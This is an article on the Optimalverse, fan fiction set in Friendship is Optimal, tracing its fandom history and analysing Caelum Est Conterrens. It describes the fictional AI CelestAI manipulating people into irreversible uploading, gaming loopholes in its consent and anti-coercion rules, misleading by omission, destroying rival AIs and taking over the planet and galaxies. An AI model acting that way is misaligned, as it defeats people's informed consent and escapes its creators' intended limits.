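# The Optimalverse: stories by other authors set in the world of Friendship is Optimal

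## Iceman's novella and the world it left to other writers

The Optimalverse is a group of stories by many authors that take place in the world of *Friendship is Optimal*, a science-fiction novella that a writer using the name Iceman published online in November 2012. In the novella, CelestAI, a superintelligent AI that runs an online game about ponies, eventually moves nearly all of humanity into the game. Iceman let other writers use the setting, and in their stories they disagree with the novella and with one another about whether a person should accept CelestAI's offer to move into the game, whether someone who accepts survives the move, and what life inside is worth.

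The ponies come from *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, an animated series that began in 2010 and ran for nine seasons. Hasbro, the toy company behind it, meant it chiefly for girls between three and eleven. It also attracted adult fans, who called themselves bronies and produced a great many drawings, songs and stories. The essayist Gwern, in the review *MLP*, attributes some of this output to a drawing style simple enough for amateurs to match, and notes that Hasbro tolerated and even encouraged fan work more than is usual for an American company. Bronies posted much of their writing on FIMFiction, a website that holds more than 150,000 stories, according to Wikipedia's article on *My Little Pony* fan fiction. The article also cites a 2018 study in which 39% of bronies said they read fan fiction almost daily. Fan fiction borrows the characters or setting of someone else's work, and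 recursive fan fiction borrows them from another piece of fan fiction. *Friendship is Optimal* is fan fiction of the television series, so the stories of the Optimalverse are recursive.

Iceman revised the novella with help from readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. According to Iceman's notices on the forum, Iceman submitted the text to FIMFiction's moderators on 13 November, and it appeared on the site the next day, in instalments. Ponyfeather Publishing (2021), a small press for pony fiction, could not print the novella alone because it was shorter than the press's 50,000-word minimum. In 2019 the press began inviting authors to contribute to an anthology.

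### From a game to an empty Earth

The story begins in 2011, in a world where AI research runs some thirty years ahead of the real one. According to the *Friendship is Optimal* entry on TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, Hasbro wants an online game to sell to the show's unexpected audience. It gives the contract to Hofvarpnir Studios, whose chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading experts on AI. Hanna fears that somebody will soon build a powerful AI badly. Loki, an AI she wrote for an earlier game, showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio switched it off. So she writes CelestAI with more care. It appears to players as Princess Celestia, the ruler of the show's pony kingdom, Equestria, and its one goal is to satisfy values through friendship and ponies.

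People play the game, Equestria Online, on a handheld device called the PonyPad. CelestAI controls every character who is not a player and composes their lines on the spot, though many players do not realise this at first. The novella shows how the game affects two men. David, a lonely student, defends Butterscotch, a shy unicorn, from another pony's bullying, and a romance follows. Lars, who cares about money and status, grows rich on the game and finds its ponies too girlish.

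CelestAI then invents a way to move a human mind into the game permanently, and negotiates the deal that opens the procedure to the public. Lars thinks poorly of the deal but goes along with it because it will make money and he can take credit for the idea. Uploading becomes legal, and people go to Equestria Experience centres to do it. Many of the first to upload are terminally ill.

Almost everyone else follows. David becomes a unicorn named Light Sparks, Lars becomes Hoppy Times, and Hanna becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister in the show. As people leave necessary but dreary jobs, society outside begins to fail, and Lars complains that his fortune is becoming useless. Suicide bombers attack centres in Afghanistan, to no effect. CelestAI also removes its competitors. It shuts down an AI that a depressed programmer had accidentally built and that was about to release a plague that would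 freeze every human face into something like a smile. It deletes the copies of Hanna's research it can find online and persuades programmers who understand that research to upload.

Within a few decades only one man remains. CelestAI cannot persuade him, and he dies on Earth as a human. Soon afterwards it starts turning the planet, and everything still alive there, into computers to run Equestria, then does the same to the rest of the solar system, the Milky Way and other galaxies. Hanna had written no rule against this, though the novella hints that she foresaw most of it and preferred it to a worse AI winning. By the end Equestria has been growing for hundreds of millions of years. CelestAI can remove boredom from any mind that wants to be rid of it, and few of the people there have tired of living.

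Gwern recalls in *MLP* that readers of the novella split about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. He gives as a typical reaction the view that Equestria would be hell and still better than the present world.

### The rules other writers inherited

Much of that disagreement goes back to the wording of CelestAI's goal. Satisfying people's values is different from improving them, and CelestAI does not judge those values morally. Hoppy Times spends most of his time drinking and having sex because that is what he wants. Satisfying someone's values also does not always mean making things easy. Newly uploaded people can walk on four legs immediately because CelestAI adjusts their minds during uploading, yet Light Sparks has to learn to do magic with his horn from scratch, almost certainly because he values starting from nothing. CelestAI works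 towards a theoretical maximum of satisfaction for each person and awards points, called bits, for progress. Light Sparks notices that an intellectual breakthrough earned him four times as many bits as a very good night of sex, and wonders whether it made him four times as happy.

The phrase "through friendship and ponies" limits how CelestAI can satisfy people's values. Nobody enters Equestria in human form, and when a human taste clashes with the setting, CelestAI looks for a compromise. For example, ponies eat no meat, so it grows plants that taste like meat for those who would miss it.

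Hanna's program also counts only the values of those it recognises as human, apparently by something like the structure of their brains. In a distant galaxy, CelestAI finds a six-limbed species that meets its definition of human and persuades its members to upload. It breaks down intelligent species that do not meet the definition, along with their planets, for material.

In the setting's vocabulary, to emigrate is to upload permanently into Equestria as a pony. The procedure scans the brain into a computer and destroys the original, so nobody can try Equestria this way and then go home. Emigrants gain perfect health and stop ageing. If they "die" in Equestria, they feel some pain and go to the hospital. They can really die only if they ask to and CelestAI concludes that death would satisfy their values.

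Hanna barred CelestAI from uploading people or altering their minds until they agree in speech or writing. However, the program's definition of consent doesn't require people to understand what they are agreeing to, or to be in a fit state to agree. CelestAI gets Lars to consent at one of the centres after a virtual beer that leaves him far drunker than one beer could make him; the novella suggests that CelestAI put the alcohol directly into his blood. A child's consent seems to count as well, since a girl named Rachel, whose mother abuses her, runs away to a centre and becomes a pegasus filly. Consent to emigrate also covers some alterations, including the ability to manage a pony's body and to find other ponies attractive.

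CelestAI may not coerce anyone into uploading either, but this rule has an even wider loophole, because it may arrange a person's circumstances so that they choose to upload. When Lars objects that this amounts to coercion, CelestAI replies that it doesn't under the definition in its program. It seldom lies outright, because a reputation for lying would make people trust it less, and relies instead on exact wording and omission. It exploits David's loneliness by telling him that attractive women at college chase a small share of domineering men, and that he has heard all his life that they want somebody nice.

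Lars's experience after uploading shows most clearly how the two restrictions work together. He spends a miserable first month as a pony, then learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, and that he would have refused the change at the start. He demands to know why CelestAI did not arrange things so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realizes that the miserable month was the arrangement. He asks for the change, and CelestAI makes it without having broken a rule at any point.

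Each emigrant lives in a shard, a part of Equestria that CelestAI builds to suit one person or a small group. A shard need not obey ordinary geometry. Light Sparks, for example, has a flat high above the street that he reaches by a short flight of stairs and a level corridor. Time in a shard can run faster or slower than outside, depending on how much computing power CelestAI gives it. Shards can also connect to each other, and James, a friend of David's from before he emigrated, keeps a coffee shop that sometimes connects to Light Sparks' shard. The population also follows the owner's tastes. Light Sparks' shard has about twenty mares to every stallion, and Hoppy Times' shard has closer to a hundred.

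Most of those mares were never human. They are created ponies, whom CelestAI makes to suit the person living in the shard. Butterscotch is the novella's main example. While David is still playing on his PonyPad, CelestAI operates her as a character. When he emigrates, CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own, and she becomes a separate mind. CelestAI keeps most of her history but rewrites parts of it, so that she has no longer been constantly bullied. Iceman has said that CelestAI values created ponies as much as humans, but their characters and desires still come from somebody else's wishes. A 2016 post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on the blog of a science-fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, lists among the story's horrors an intelligence that "compiles sophonts instrumentally to satisfy the values of other sophonts", a sophont being any creature that thinks. The post criticizes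 CelestAI for never examining those values first.

### What the novella leaves untold

Iceman later added written rules for the setting, but the novella had already defined these mechanics clearly enough for other people to reason from them. One early reader of *Caelum Est Conterrens*, a story by the fan-fiction writer Chatoyance, complained that its PonyPad had a battery-powered wireless controller, and pointed out that the novella had set the device's price at no more than $50, with a monthly subscription. Another commenter, clearly Iceman, was less strict and accepted a CelestAI with an unfamiliar voice as long as it followed its programming to its logical conclusion, since it would adjust its manner to each person. Iceman added that critics had been right to fault the novella for having CelestAI speak to every character in the same way.

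That concession points to how few characters the novella had room for. It shows how someone comes to upload mainly through David and Lars, and CelestAI persuades each of them through a carefully chosen weakness. One of Chatoyance's readers thought *Caelum Est Conterrens* filled a gap Iceman had left by showing how normal players become involved enough to consider emigrating. Its heroine, Síofra, is a middle-aged woman who buys a PonyPad because she wants to play the game, and the story follows her through evenings at home as her attachment grows.

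The novella passes quickly over the collapse of the outside world, in which workers leave, money stops mattering and the human species is gone in a few decades. Contributors to TV Tropes wonder what those years were like for the people who stayed and watched, and what the inhabitants of other planets went through when CelestAI arrived to take their matter. Defoloce's *Always Say No* takes up the question of those who stayed on Earth, and begins when most of the population has already gone. According to TV Tropes, its main character is Greg, a former US Army soldier whom CelestAI recruits to reach people who have at last become willing to upload.

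Iceman gives little space to the refusers, the people who are still unwilling. Apart from the bombers in Afghanistan and an enraged restaurant owner who smashes a statue at one of the centres with a frying pan, the novella's chief example is the last man, who matters to the plot mainly because CelestAI cannot use the planet until he is dead. The novella barely explores why somebody would hold out for decades against a persuader who knows more psychology than any human.

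The novella gives more attention to daily life after uploading, but mostly to Light Sparks with his magic and Hoppy Times with his beer. It then skips ages ahead, to when Equestria has grown too large for an unmodified mind to comprehend. Later writers could fill the time in between with people who wanted other things.

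## How other authors came to share the setting

Iceman left those gaps for other people to fill. According to TV Tropes, Iceman wrote only one story in the setting, gave others permission to write their own, and opened a group for them on FIMFiction. Its members run thousands of such groups, on subjects from proofreading to particular characters. FIMFiction had opened in July 2011, sixteen months before the novella appeared there, and by July 2015 it had 185,014 registered users and 86,009 stories.

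TV Tropes' *Fan Verse* page describes two ways fans build up a setting over many stories. One writer or a team may write a long run of stories in the same continuity, or a single story may become so popular that other people use it as a framework for their own. In the second case, the original writer may or may not accept the other stories as part of the same world. The Optimalverse formed in the second way. Iceman's permission made it clear that others could write in the setting, but not which of their stories were part of Iceman's world.

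Several other pony settings also began with one story. *Fallout: Equestria*, a crossover with the *Fallout* video games, runs to 608,000 words, so the writers who followed it had a detailed world to work from. Iceman's novella is less than a tenth as long, so anyone who adopted its world had to make up far more of it.

### The Conversion Bureau

Pony fans already had a large shared setting in which humans become ponies, and it had gone badly in ways relevant to Iceman's. According to the article *The Conversion Bureau* on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, a writer called Blaze started the setting in 2011 with a story about Ethan, a young man who wants to be a pony. In the story, Equestria has appeared on Earth, and a magical barrier that harms humans is spreading from its borders. The ponies offer a potion that permanently turns humans into ponies.

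Blaze had modest aims. He wanted to send humans to Equestria and back, compare the two worlds, and explain why the show has no humans, less grimly than the stories in which Equestria was a ruined future Earth. Readers objected that people who must change species or die hardly have a choice, and some called the plot genocide. Blaze gave up after four chapters, partly because of the backlash and partly because he had lost interest. He has admitted that his writing was not good enough for the idea.

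Other writers tried to improve on the idea. The most influential was Chatoyance, later the author of *Caelum Est Conterrens*. Her Conversion Bureau stories total more than 800,000 words, according to TV Tropes' page *The Chatoverse*. In them, Earth is already dying when the ponies arrive. A corporation owned by 600 families governs the planet's nineteen billion people, and Equestria will replace Earth within eight years. Her version of the potion changes the mind as well as the body. It removes negative thoughts and makes the drinker loyal to Celestia, even if the drinker was fighting the ponies the day before. According to Fanlore, she established so many of the setting's conventions that her version overshadowed Blaze's.

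The setting's characters argue about the potion as fiercely as its readers did. TV Tropes describes two recurring terrorist groups. The Human Liberation Front attacks ponies, while Ponification for Earth's Rebirth regards becoming a pony as a sacrament and wants to transform every human, willing or not.

The opposing writers set up their own group, first called the Anti-Conversion Bureau and later the Alternative Conversion Bureau. Its stories treat the transformation as horror or have humanity fight back and win. Chatoyance claimed in a February 2012 blog post that hers was the definitive version of the setting. According to Fanlore, merely mentioning her name in some places could start a flame war at the height of the dispute. The fighting spread beyond FIMFiction, and both TV Tropes and SpaceBattles, a forum with many fan-fiction writers, had to restrict discussion of the subject. The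 two sides eventually agreed to leave each other alone.

One of the quarrels was about permission. Krass McWriter, another Conversion Bureau author, challenged people to write or continue a story in somebody else's universe, but didn't tell them to ask that person first. Chatoyance responded with *Ten Minutes: Aftermath*, which continued a story by Brony of Steel but reversed its pro-human message. According to TV Tropes, Brony of Steel learned of the continuation only when Chatoyance advertised it in the comments under his story. Many readers of both stories were furious. Writers who used Iceman's setting could not get into this kind of trouble with Iceman, but they still could with another contributor if they continued that contributor's plot.

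The two settings are close enough that TV Tropes discusses *Caelum Est Conterrens* on the same page as Chatoyance's Conversion Bureau stories and calls it "kinda-sorta" related to them. In both, people are asked to give up being human permanently, and the Earth ends. She had already put artificial intelligence into some of her Conversion Bureau stories, including one in which grey goo, a mass of self-copying machines, has eaten the planet. Some of her readers also saw the connection, and one wondered in a comment on the first chapter of *Caelum* whether it would turn into a mirror image of the Conversion Bureau.

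They differ most in what happens to someone who refuses. Blaze's barrier kills anyone who stays human, so the offer has a deadline. CelestAI must get each person's consent, however loosely its program defines it, and the last man in Iceman's novella refuses until he dies.

The settings also differ in whether their creators meant them to be disturbing. Blaze was surprised to hear that his story was sinister. Iceman wanted readers to worry about AI, though TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' subjective reactions, notes that some people had to be told that the novella was cosmic horror and not a wish come true. Iceman's premises already give grounds for objecting to CelestAI, so a hostile writer can accept them all and still write a story against emigrating. Critics of the Conversion Bureau more often changed the premises, which led to a rival setting and then a rival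 group. Optimalverse writers probably had less reason to split into separate groups.

### The Rules of the Optimalverse

The Optimalverse also has a written guide, The Rules of the Optimalverse. TV Tropes says the guide fills in several blanks and lists it under "All There in the Manual", the site's heading for facts about a story that appear only in accompanying material.

In the novella, Iceman explained CelestAI's restrictions mostly where they affected the main characters, so writers with different characters soon need more detail. Some answers follow from the novella's scenes. Rachel provides a precedent for a child emigrating alone, and Lars for CelestAI accepting a drunk man's agreement. Other answers have had to come from Iceman separately. For example, a writer whose heroine is a created pony needs to know whether CelestAI would sacrifice her for the human she was made to please.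 TV Tropes records a comment Iceman made outside the story that CelestAI values the two equally, which largely settles the question.

Iceman cannot keep a story that breaks the rules off FIMFiction, because the site's moderators decide what appears there. Iceman had to submit the novella to them too. But other fans may not regard a story that ignores the rules as canon-compatible, meaning consistent with the novella and the agreed rules. The label had some practical effect when Ponyfeather Publishing was planning its anthology, as the editor asked the FIMFiction group which stories mattered most to the setting's "canon-compatible lore".

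Some fan settings are controlled much more tightly. TV Tropes describes the Infinite Loops, a crossover by a great many authors in which the characters of every fictional world keep reliving the same events. The crossover has guidelines for each loop and a master list that determines which pieces are canon. In the Transcendence setting, which grew out of the cartoon *Gravity Falls* and has no central story, the moderators of a blog have final authority, although they use it lightly. Altered Destinies, a family of stories about the manga *Ranma ½*, is at the other extreme, so large that its authors aren't sure what belongs to it.

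The Optimalverse has a founding text and a set of rules but apparently no official list of stories. Ponyfeather's editor had read the novella years earlier and knew that it had offshoots, but had to ask Iceman and the group which ones were important.

The Optimalverse has no central editor, so writers can refer to events in each other's stories without anyone ruling on whether those events happened. Each time another writer uses an event, it becomes a little more firmly part of the shared history. Writers can also form smaller continuities within the larger one. TV Tropes has a separate page for an offshoot called *The Horizonverse*, which, judging by its name, is one of these.

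Iceman's setting suits this loose arrangement because CelestAI builds each shard separately, so two stories set in different shards can hardly contradict each other about the landscape, the inhabitants or even the speed of time. Contradictions matter much more on Earth, where all the characters share one history. The game has to come first, followed by uploading, the collapse and the death of the last man. If a writer destroys a real city, other writers who accept that story have to treat the city as destroyed.

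### What readers checked in *Caelum Est Conterrens*

Readers did much of the work of keeping the stories consistent. Researchers who have studied pony fan fiction call the way its writers learn "distributed mentoring", because they get small pieces of advice from many people rather than learning from one teacher. The comments on the first chapters of *Caelum Est Conterrens* are a good example, although most are just praise.

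Chatoyance linked her story to Iceman's novella through a banner at the top of every page, and she pointed out the banner to a reader who asked where the universe came from. She seems to have started posting in the winter after the novella appeared, since one commenter looked forward to reading the story over the winter break. At least one offshoot came before it, as another commenter was glad to see one more "side story" and hoped that such a well-known author would bring the setting the attention it deserved. Her reputation also discouraged a fan of the novella, who had been thinking of writing something in the setting but now feared that it would look silly next to hers.

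One reader, Genjen, admired how everything CelestAI does in the novella follows from its core programming, and was a little concerned that Chatoyance would change its personality to suit her plot. Iceman replied that this was "my main worry" too, and described the mood as cautious optimism. In the same reply, Iceman accepted a different voice for CelestAI, provided that its logic stayed the same.

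That ruling helped later authors because it separated style from behaviour. They could make CelestAI motherly, playful or curt, since it would choose whatever manner worked best on each character. By the same standard, they could not have it give up on somebody out of embarrassment or lose interest in ponies halfway through. Iceman used the name "Celest-A.I." only once in the novella and otherwise called the character Celestia, and people writing about the story have since spelled the name in several ways.

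Readers applied the same reasoning to small things. Genjen was puzzled to find a pause button in *Caelum*'s version of Equestria Online, because a multiplayer game can't normally stop for one player. Genjen then reasoned from the novella's premise that CelestAI would provide a pause button if a player valued having one. Chatoyance explained that the button affects only the player's own character, whom nothing can harm until the player returns, while the rest of the world carries on. She suggested thinking of it as a button for becoming a ghost, useful when a player needs the bathroom at a tense moment.

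Genjen accepted this but decided that a PonyPad made for Genjen would have no such button, because for Genjen the danger of stepping away was part of the fun of online games. Genjen recalled a friend who had once left a character where an ogre boss was due to appear, and another time had left it underwater, where it drowned. Genjen had now drawn two different devices from one rule of the setting, and neither contradicted the novella.

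Unlike details that CelestAI could vary to please each player, the price of the PonyPad was the same for everyone. The reader who checked the price against the novella also disliked the wireless controller, mainly because changing the batteries would be a nuisance. Neither point affected the plot, and the reader still called *Caelum* a good story.

Other comments were about tone. Two readers disagreed over the scene in which the game first says the heroine's name, Síofra, and pronounces it perfectly. Speven Dillberg found this disturbing because no one had told the game how to say it. Listic thought that a player starting a new game accepts such things and wants to be entertained. Speven Dillberg conceded that the unease might come from having read the novella and knowing what CelestAI does later.

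The most learned correction was to the title, in which Chatoyance had used a Latin form ending in *-entem*. A commenter explained that the verb "to be" does not take an object, so the words on both sides of it must be in the nominative, the case for the subject of a sentence. *Caelum*, "heaven", is also neuter, and *-entem* is only for masculine and feminine words. Chatoyance said she had known she would get it wrong, and wondered how much trouble it would be to change the cover art. She also asked whether the verb should come last. The commenter said either order was good Latin, but hers echoed *Friendship Is Magic*.

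The finished title means "Heaven is terrifying". The commenter had recommended a form with one fewer *r*, but the extra *r* is necessary because *conterens* comes from a verb that means to grind or wear away.

### Two books in 2021

By 2021 there were enough stories in the setting for two printed anthologies. The first came from a writing contest called Optimized World. It went to print around September, according to a reader who recommended it in the comments on Ponyfeather Publishing's own announcement two months later.

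Ponyfeather's book took longer. The editor first wanted to publish a single volume of the most important Optimalverse stories, and Iceman agreed to help choose them. But nearly all the stories people named were novels, including *Caelum Est Conterrens*, *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat* by Eakin, and both *Spiraling Upwards* and *All the President's Horses* by pjabrony. One book could hold only a few works of that length, and the editor did not have time to produce a series.

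Iceman and the editor therefore had to choose between a handful of long stories and a wider selection of shorter ones. They chose the wider selection and tried to include authors who had contributed a lot to the setting, even when an author's best-known work was too long to print. The editor admitted being somewhat afraid that nobody would like a book meant to please everybody.

Ponyfeather announced the resulting book, *Badge Granted*, on 24 November 2021, two years after sending out the first invitations. It contains fifteen works by fifteen authors and a preface in which Iceman looks back on the novella and the growth of the setting. At about 250,000 words and more than 700 pages, it was the second-longest book the press had produced. The contributions average around 17,000 words, but their lengths vary widely, and one is a two-page poem.

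The selection in *Badge Granted* gives a fair idea of how many people wrote in the Optimalverse and in how many forms, but it leaves out most of the stories that fans consider central.

The stories' unusual formats caused some of the delay. One contributor had written pages of chatroom conversation, and the editor had to design a style for it, test it in several rounds of printed proofs and apply it to each message by hand. Several authors had used the pop-up notices that appear when a player earns an achievement, which gave the book its title, *Badge Granted*. The editor set the headings in a modern sans serif instead of Garamond, Ponyfeather's usual typeface. Garamond suited the old-fashioned Equestria of the television series, but the editor reasoned that even the stories that never leave Equestria take place inside a computer.

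### Recordings, a convention panel and the site today

Fans have also engaged with the setting outside written fiction. Several people have read the novella aloud on YouTube, and TV Tropes singles out the version by a channel called FandangoTV. An electronic song, which TV Tropes describes as eerie and strangely soothing, is called "Heaven is Terrifying", the English meaning of Chatoyance's title. Some fans held a panel at a convention called LooneyCon, where they analysed the setting and explained parts of it from outside the stories. One of them mentioned the panel under the *Badge Granted* announcement for readers who wanted more background.

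TV Tropes has given five of the offshoots pages of their own. Besides *The Horizonverse*, *Caelum Est Conterrens* and Eakin's novel, they are Defoloce's *Always Say No* and a story called *Let's Play: Equestria Online!*

FIMFiction, where the Optimalverse began, is still running, but it is harder to join than it was when Iceman opened the group. In June 2025 the site switched off registration because spammers were creating so many accounts. As of October 2026 only the staff can create accounts, and new writers have to request one on the site's Discord chat server before they can post a story. Anyone can still read the stories without an account.

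## The case for uploading, as Caelum Est Conterrens makes it

Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens*, one of the novels too long for *Badge Granted*, makes the fullest case for emigrating. Chatoyance posted it on FIMFiction a chapter at a time and also put it on her own website, with "Heaven Is Terrifying" under the Latin title. It follows one woman from the day she buys a PonyPad to her first day as a pony and into her life afterward.

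The woman, Síofra Aisling, is forty-six, lives in Berlin, hates her job and can't stand her coworkers. Her first name is an Irish word for a changeling, the fairy child left in place of a human one, and her surname means a dream or vision. Unlike the novella's terminally ill emigrants, or Rachel with her abusive mother, Síofra faces no emergency. Her life is unhappy in ordinary ways, so she has more to lose than a dying man, and a case that works for her would work for a great many people.

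In the story's blurb, Chatoyance asks whether Síofra can even hope to understand what permanent emigration means. She also asks whether Síofra can trust CelestAI, which she calls the more important question.

### From the PonyPad to the chair

The early chapters are cheerful on the surface. One reader admitted to "squeeing along with Síofra" as she carried her new PonyPad home. Chatoyance works a section of the device's user manual into the narrative, which another reader had never seen a writer do. A third replied "Ha!" to the manual's line "No in-app purchases at all". The promise is probably true, since CelestAI eventually wants Síofra's consent to emigrate and has no need to sell her extras.

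Next, the game says her name. Síofra is pronounced roughly SHEE-fra, and living in Berlin, she must be used to hearing people get it wrong. The game gets it right the first time, which pleasantly surprises Síofra but unsettled some readers of the novella. Much of the early story has this double effect. One reader's whole comment was "So manipulative and not."

CelestAI then fits the game to her, including, as Iceman supposed, its tone of voice. Equestria Online also has the usual rewards, such as bits, badges and high-score boards. According to TV Tropes, these serve only to let players boast and to steer them by appealing to the part of the mind that likes rising numbers. Readers of *Caelum* hardly mention the rewards, but they noticed that CelestAI tells Síofra to go to bed.

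CelestAI sends Síofra to bed, as a parent would, while a company that depends on its players' attention would want her to stay up. CelestAI gives up an hour or two of play, and Síofra learns that CelestAI will put her health ahead of her playing. The reader who brought up the scene called it "priceless" and could easily imagine it happening.

Outside the game, her kitchen counters are covered in ramen and she is doing badly at work. One of Chatoyance's readers could not work out whether this began before or after she bought the PonyPad, partly because the chapter jumps in time and switches from past to present tense. The order matters a good deal to the case for emigrating. If she was already struggling, the game gave her somewhere better to spend her evenings, but if her problems began later, the game made her life worse and then offered her a way out. Chatoyance may not have intended the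 ambiguity, but someone who had played every night for months might not be able to say which came first either.

By the time Síofra emigrates, she already has a second life in Equestria. She has her own bedroom in the castle at Canterlot, the capital. Limeade, a pony who works there as a maid, is a close friend, and a stallion called Thunder Steed is in love with her, although she hasn't quite noticed. She has also tried the virtual reality at an Equestria Experience centre, which showed her CelestAI far more vividly than a handheld screen could. Each step involves her a little more in Equestria, and emigration is the only one after which she can't go home.

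She has a tough time deciding, as CelestAI later says, and she is ashamed of having made such a fuss. In the end she walks past the plastic statue of Pinkie Pie outside the centre, sits down in the chair and says that she wishes to emigrate.

In chapter 10, "Her First Breath", Chatoyance first describes what happens to Síofra's body. Over ten hours, wires thinner than a blood cell grow along the branches of her brain cells, record each synapse and replace the brain with a metal copy. Machines then chill the corpse to below −200 °C, shatter it into powder and sift out the metal for reuse. The rest goes into bags of compost, which a firm called Celestial Gardeners sells as the finest on the market.

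After this Síofra wakes up in her castle bed as Lavender Rhapsody, a pale mare with a red mane. Thunder Steed is there and embraces her so eagerly that he ends up half on the bed. She can walk at once. She eats lunch and dinner, discovers cider, meets Limeade's boyfriend (a film actor named Rhubarb Grommish) and gets her first kiss from Thunder Steed. At the end of the day CelestAI tucks her in, sings her a lullaby from the television series and stays, lying on the covers beside her. In Berlin, when CelestAI told her to go to bed, Síofra had to put down the PonyPad and go alone.

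### What she leaves behind

Chatoyance's Caelum Est Conterrens starts its case for uploading with Síofra's sense of smell, rather than with death, as most arguments for living forever do. As a child, Síofra rode her bicycle down a flight of stairs, hit her head on the bottom step and permanently lost half her sense of smell. CelestAI repairs this when it uploads her, along with damage from tiny strokes and other falls, most of which she had learned to ignore because nobody could heal it. When she wakes up, she can smell flowers, her own coat and the fibres of the bedclothes.

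Her first two meals are so intense that by dessert that evening she is convinced she has never really tasted food before. CelestAI tells her that they would have tasted much the same to her as a young child. It explains that by maturity people have lost more than half their taste buds and nearly as much of their sense of smell, even without accidents or disease.

This presents ageing as an injury Síofra has already suffered, so she can see the point of emigrating without imagining herself at eighty. It also makes the offer seem modest. CelestAI could presumably give her senses no human has ever had, but on the first day it only restores what her own senses have lost, and Chatoyance calls their full use humanity's birthright. Someone who distrusts promises of superhuman bliss may still want to be able to smell properly again.

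Ageing has also closed off choices, since few women of forty-six can still conceive. When Síofra learns that ponies are born in Equestria, CelestAI tells her that she can raise foals of her own and someday have grandchildren. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI has shortened pregnancy to three months and made it painless. Síofra worries that her children might be other emigrants, but CelestAI assures her that they would be entirely new beings. It adds that some emigrants have chosen to be born again as foals because an unhappy childhood had ruined the rest of their lives. No treatment on Earth could give anyone a different childhood, although medicine might one day cure Síofra's nose.

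Money plays a smaller part. Shortly before uploading, Síofra thinks about having no money, and the ramen on her counters fits a tight budget. In the novella, Lars resents his fortune losing value as people emigrate, but Síofra has no fortune to lose. People who have less on Earth give up less by leaving, so the case is strongest for those the old world treated worst.

Síofra also leaves very little company behind. She can't stand her colleagues, while in Equestria Limeade wipes away a tear at her arrival and Thunder Steed says that his world is now complete. People who do have someone on Earth can stay with them if they both upload. Chatoyance's Equestria has more than three million shards. Some exist for a single emigrant who has no interest in other humans, but far more are home to families and friends who wanted to live together. The most common kind mixes emigrants with created ponies.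 A friend whom CelestAI made for the purpose may be worth less than one who could have chosen otherwise, but Síofra's alternative to Limeade is the people at her office.

As society empties, people have another reason to emigrate, though at this point it mostly concerns the future. Chatoyance gives CelestAI's population as more than a hundred billion minds, and shortly afterwards as more than a hundred million of human level, so it's hard to tell how many people have left Earth. Enough remain that people still buy garden compost, but everyone can see that more will leave. Each nurse or bus driver who emigrates makes life a little harder for those who stay, and some of them then emigrate too. Someone who expects to go eventually has little to gain by waiting through the worst years.

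Chatoyance also has a low opinion of Earth as it already was. According to TV Tropes, *Caelum* describes the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant as "a nightmare disaster that would murder people for hundreds of years", which is far worse than radiation scientists expect. TV Tropes lists the line among the recurring anti-nuclear messages in her work. This small detail helps the case for uploading, since any world looks better next to a poisoned one. Her earlier Conversion Bureau stories made Earth look much worse, with a corporation ruling a dying planet. In *Caelum*, most of Síofra's reasons for leaving would hold in the real Berlin.

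CelestAI created only some of the reasons to upload. People were ageing, poor and lonely long before it existed, but society is emptying because CelestAI is persuading people to leave. It can't fairly count that as a point in favour of its offer, though anyone deciding whether to go has to consider it. CelestAI has narrowed people's choices even in dealing with ageing. Machines that can trace every synapse in a brain could presumably mend a damaged nose, but Síofra has to become a pony to get hers back, because CelestAI satisfies values only through friendship and ponies.

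The last reason to upload is that everything in Equestria pays attention to Síofra. When she silently wonders why her new legs feel so natural, CelestAI answers aloud that she would not have valued learning to walk like a newborn. It knows her thoughts and feelings before she does. It still asks at bedtime whether something is troubling her, and she guesses that this is because being asked satisfies values too.

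The setting also appeals to somebody with a miserable job. In the review *MLP*, Gwern argues that the television series shows a utopia people would want to live in, because its characters are mostly young adults who grow through their work and friendships. For example, Rarity opens several shops, and the anxious Fluttershy eventually founds an animal refuge. Síofra's first day is more like a holiday, filled with food and affection, but she has moved to a place where work can be a source of pride.

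### Whether Síofra can trust CelestAI

CelestAI wants everyone to upload because it can then satisfy their values more completely, so its advice is not neutral. TV Tropes classes it as a complicated kind of false friend because it is nice to people to get their cooperation. When a character in the novella presses it on this, it replies that its friendship is real even though it has a purpose. Everything it does for Síofra in Berlin, such as sending her to bed, is what either a friend or a skilled recruiter would do.

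CelestAI's behaviour after the upload is better evidence. Once Síofra is in Equestria, CelestAI has the consent it needed, and a swindler would lose interest in her. Instead, CelestAI spends the evening reassuring her. This rules out the simplest kind of fraud, in which CelestAI was kind only to get her consent. It does not show that CelestAI wants what is best for Síofra by any standard except its own, because its goal all along was to keep her satisfied.

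Chatoyance adds testimony that does not come from CelestAI. In the description of the machines under Europe, outside Síofra's point of view, the narrator says that CelestAI loves all the minds in its keeping, if love means caring for others' needs and safety and considering them more important than oneself. This defines love by conduct and leaves open whether CelestAI feels anything. Still, the narrator, whom CelestAI can't have persuaded, judges it more warmly than the novella encourages readers to.

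Síofra never hears the narrator. Her own agreement is weak evidence too, because CelestAI can persuade practically anyone in the novella and would probably have won her over whether or not emigrating was right for her. She can check the half of the argument about Earth, since she knows her age and how much she dislikes her job. But almost everything she knows about Equestria, including what she saw in the virtual reality, comes from CelestAI.

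The problem is sharpest in the bedroom scene, when Síofra tries to remember how she left. Her last clear memory is of walking past the plastic Pinkie Pie. She barely remembers the chair and has only a faint impression of having no money. She asks CelestAI what she was thinking and whether she was scared. CelestAI looks at the moon for a moment, then says it does not know because it was not yet connected to her mind. It explains that emigrants seldom keep the last few minutes because the brain has no time to consolidate the memories.

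The explanation is plausible, since people who are knocked unconscious often forget the minutes before the blow. To its credit, CelestAI also admits the limits of what it observed. It can report that her heart was beating fast and that she lay back and did not clutch the arms of the chair as some people do. It says that she consented in a clear, firm voice and was very brave.

But Síofra's agreement was the one thing CelestAI needed from her, and she cannot remember giving it. The only witness is CelestAI, which wanted her to agree. CelestAI also does not address the one odd thing she does remember, her thought about having no money. It got Lars drunk before he consented, so readers have some reason to wonder what happened in the minutes she cannot remember. Nothing in the chapter suggests that it did anything similar to Síofra, but she would have no way of finding out.

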